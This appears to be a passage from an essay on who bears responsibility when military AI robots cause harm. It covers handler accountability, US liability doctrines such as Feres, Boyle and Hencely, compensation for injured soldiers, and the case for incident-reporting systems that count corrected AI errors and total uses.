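Wood recognises that the comparison has limits. A dog's mistake affects one place, while a mistake in networked software can spread to many weapons. Dogs err out of fear or frenzy, whereas AI systems err because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference. Handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites an American bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A handler could reduce this danger by working with the same software in a series of replaceable machines.

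Familiarity is also weaker protection against rare faults than Wood suggests. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 uses, a handler who has used it 500 times has a 61% chance of never having seen one. A software update can change the system's behaviour overnight, while a dog's character rarely changes so fast. A handler also usually works with one dog, whereas the US Army hopes that one soldier will run many robots.

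The greatest danger is that an army adopts only half of the proposal, making soldiers responsible for whatever their machines do without involving them in training or letting them refuse to use the system. That would create Elish's crumple zone on purpose. Handlers should answer for ignoring signs they could have recognised, and the people who approved the software should answer for faults no handler could have noticed.

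### Who pays under US law

An injured American soldier generally can't sue the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred claims for injuries "incident to military service", even though a statute had made the government liable for many of its employees' wrongs. Justice Clarence Thomas (2025), in *Carter v. United States*, objected that the exception is not in the statute and that the Court has never given a coherent reason for it.

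The Feres rule is very broad. In *Beck v. United States*, Thomas (2025) describes an Air Force sergeant killed by a civilian government employee driving a government vehicle. Lower courts relied on Feres to dismiss his widow's claim. If the rule covers that death, it almost certainly covers an infantryman run over by an Army robot during an attack.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Beck v. United States* in November 2025, although Justice Gorsuch would have taken the case, according to SCOTUSblog. In June 2026, Wright's *When You Are Injured on Active Duty Because of the Negligence of Someone* still said that service members could not sue the government but might be able to sue a contractor. Congress can make exceptions to this bar and, as the law firm Rieders Travis notes, has already allowed payments for some military medical malpractice.

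Whether a soldier can sue the robot's manufacturer depends on Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Court ruled that a manufacturer has a defence against such claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers involved.

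The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 22, 2026) limits how far contractors can extend that protection. In 2016, an Afghan employee of a contractor at Bagram Airfield built a bomb and attacked the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered brain injuries. The Army found that the contractor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The Court held, six to three, that the contractor's work in a war zone did not block Hencely's suit against it, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of.

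Neither case was about a robot, but together they suggest how courts would treat one:

| Cause of the soldier's injury | Is the contractor likely to have a defence under Boyle? |
|---|---|
| A precise design that the Army approved, after the manufacturer had warned of its dangers | Yes |
| A badly fitted part, or software that differs from the approved version | No |
| A feature the contract didn't specify, such as what the robot does when it loses its link | Generally not |
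| A fault in a stock commercial model | Generally not |
| A contractor's technician who ignored the Army's safety instructions | No, by the reasoning in Hencely |

Without the defence, the soldier still has to prove that the contractor was at fault and that the fault caused the injury.

Trained software doesn't fit the Boyle test neatly. An army may specify that a program must recognise 95% of enemy vehicles, but nobody writes down how it should recognise each one. A soldier hit by mistake could argue that the contract didn't specify the feature at fault. The soldier could cite the Court's own example of a manufacturer with no protection, whose contract specifies an air conditioner's cooling power but not its construction. The manufacturer could reply that the Army tested and approved that exact version of the software. Its case would be stronger if the Army also chose the threshold, which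 sets the balance between false alarms and misses.

Suits like these can also draw courts into military decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) summarises the dissenting justices' warning that contractors will defend themselves by blaming the military, and that courts may demand sensitive documents and testimony. The worry is realistic for robots, since a manufacturer would have good reason to blame the operator. Congress could restore wider protection for contractors or narrow it further.

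An injured soldier can usually get military medical care and disability benefits without proving that anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller's argument supports separating payment from blame. In their example, a company sells a useful malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. But government benefits don't pressure a manufacturer to fix its robot, so lawsuits over real defects are still useful.

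### Recording AI incidents

The malaria drug also shows why armies need records. They can't tell from one patient's hallucination whether the drug is causing more harm than it should, or from one friendly-fire accident whether a weapon meets its required reliability. Blanchard and colleagues list obligatory reporting among the measures that could reduce the risks of autonomous weapons. The US services already have a model in their mishap systems, which classify accidents by injury severity and damage cost.

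Pooling reports would help units detect rare faults. Suppose 50 units each use a robot 100 times a year, and the robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 uses. A single unit has about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least two such mistakes in a year, which it would need to recognise a pattern. All the units together would see about five a year.

The mishap rules depend mainly on injury and damage, so copying them exactly would miss much of what matters. If software labels a friendly vehicle as hostile and the operator corrects it in time, the error causes no injury or damage. An AI incident system should therefore also count corrected mistakes and total uses, and record what the operator saw.

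Soldiers may not report mistakes if they expect punishment. Military safety investigations can promise witnesses confidentiality and leave discipline to a separate inquiry, and reports of mistakes involving AI would need similar protection. But an injured soldier may then be unable to use those statements in court. Automatic logs would reduce this conflict because they don't depend on anyone confessing. They would also reveal errors the operator never noticed, provided someone later checks what the target really was.
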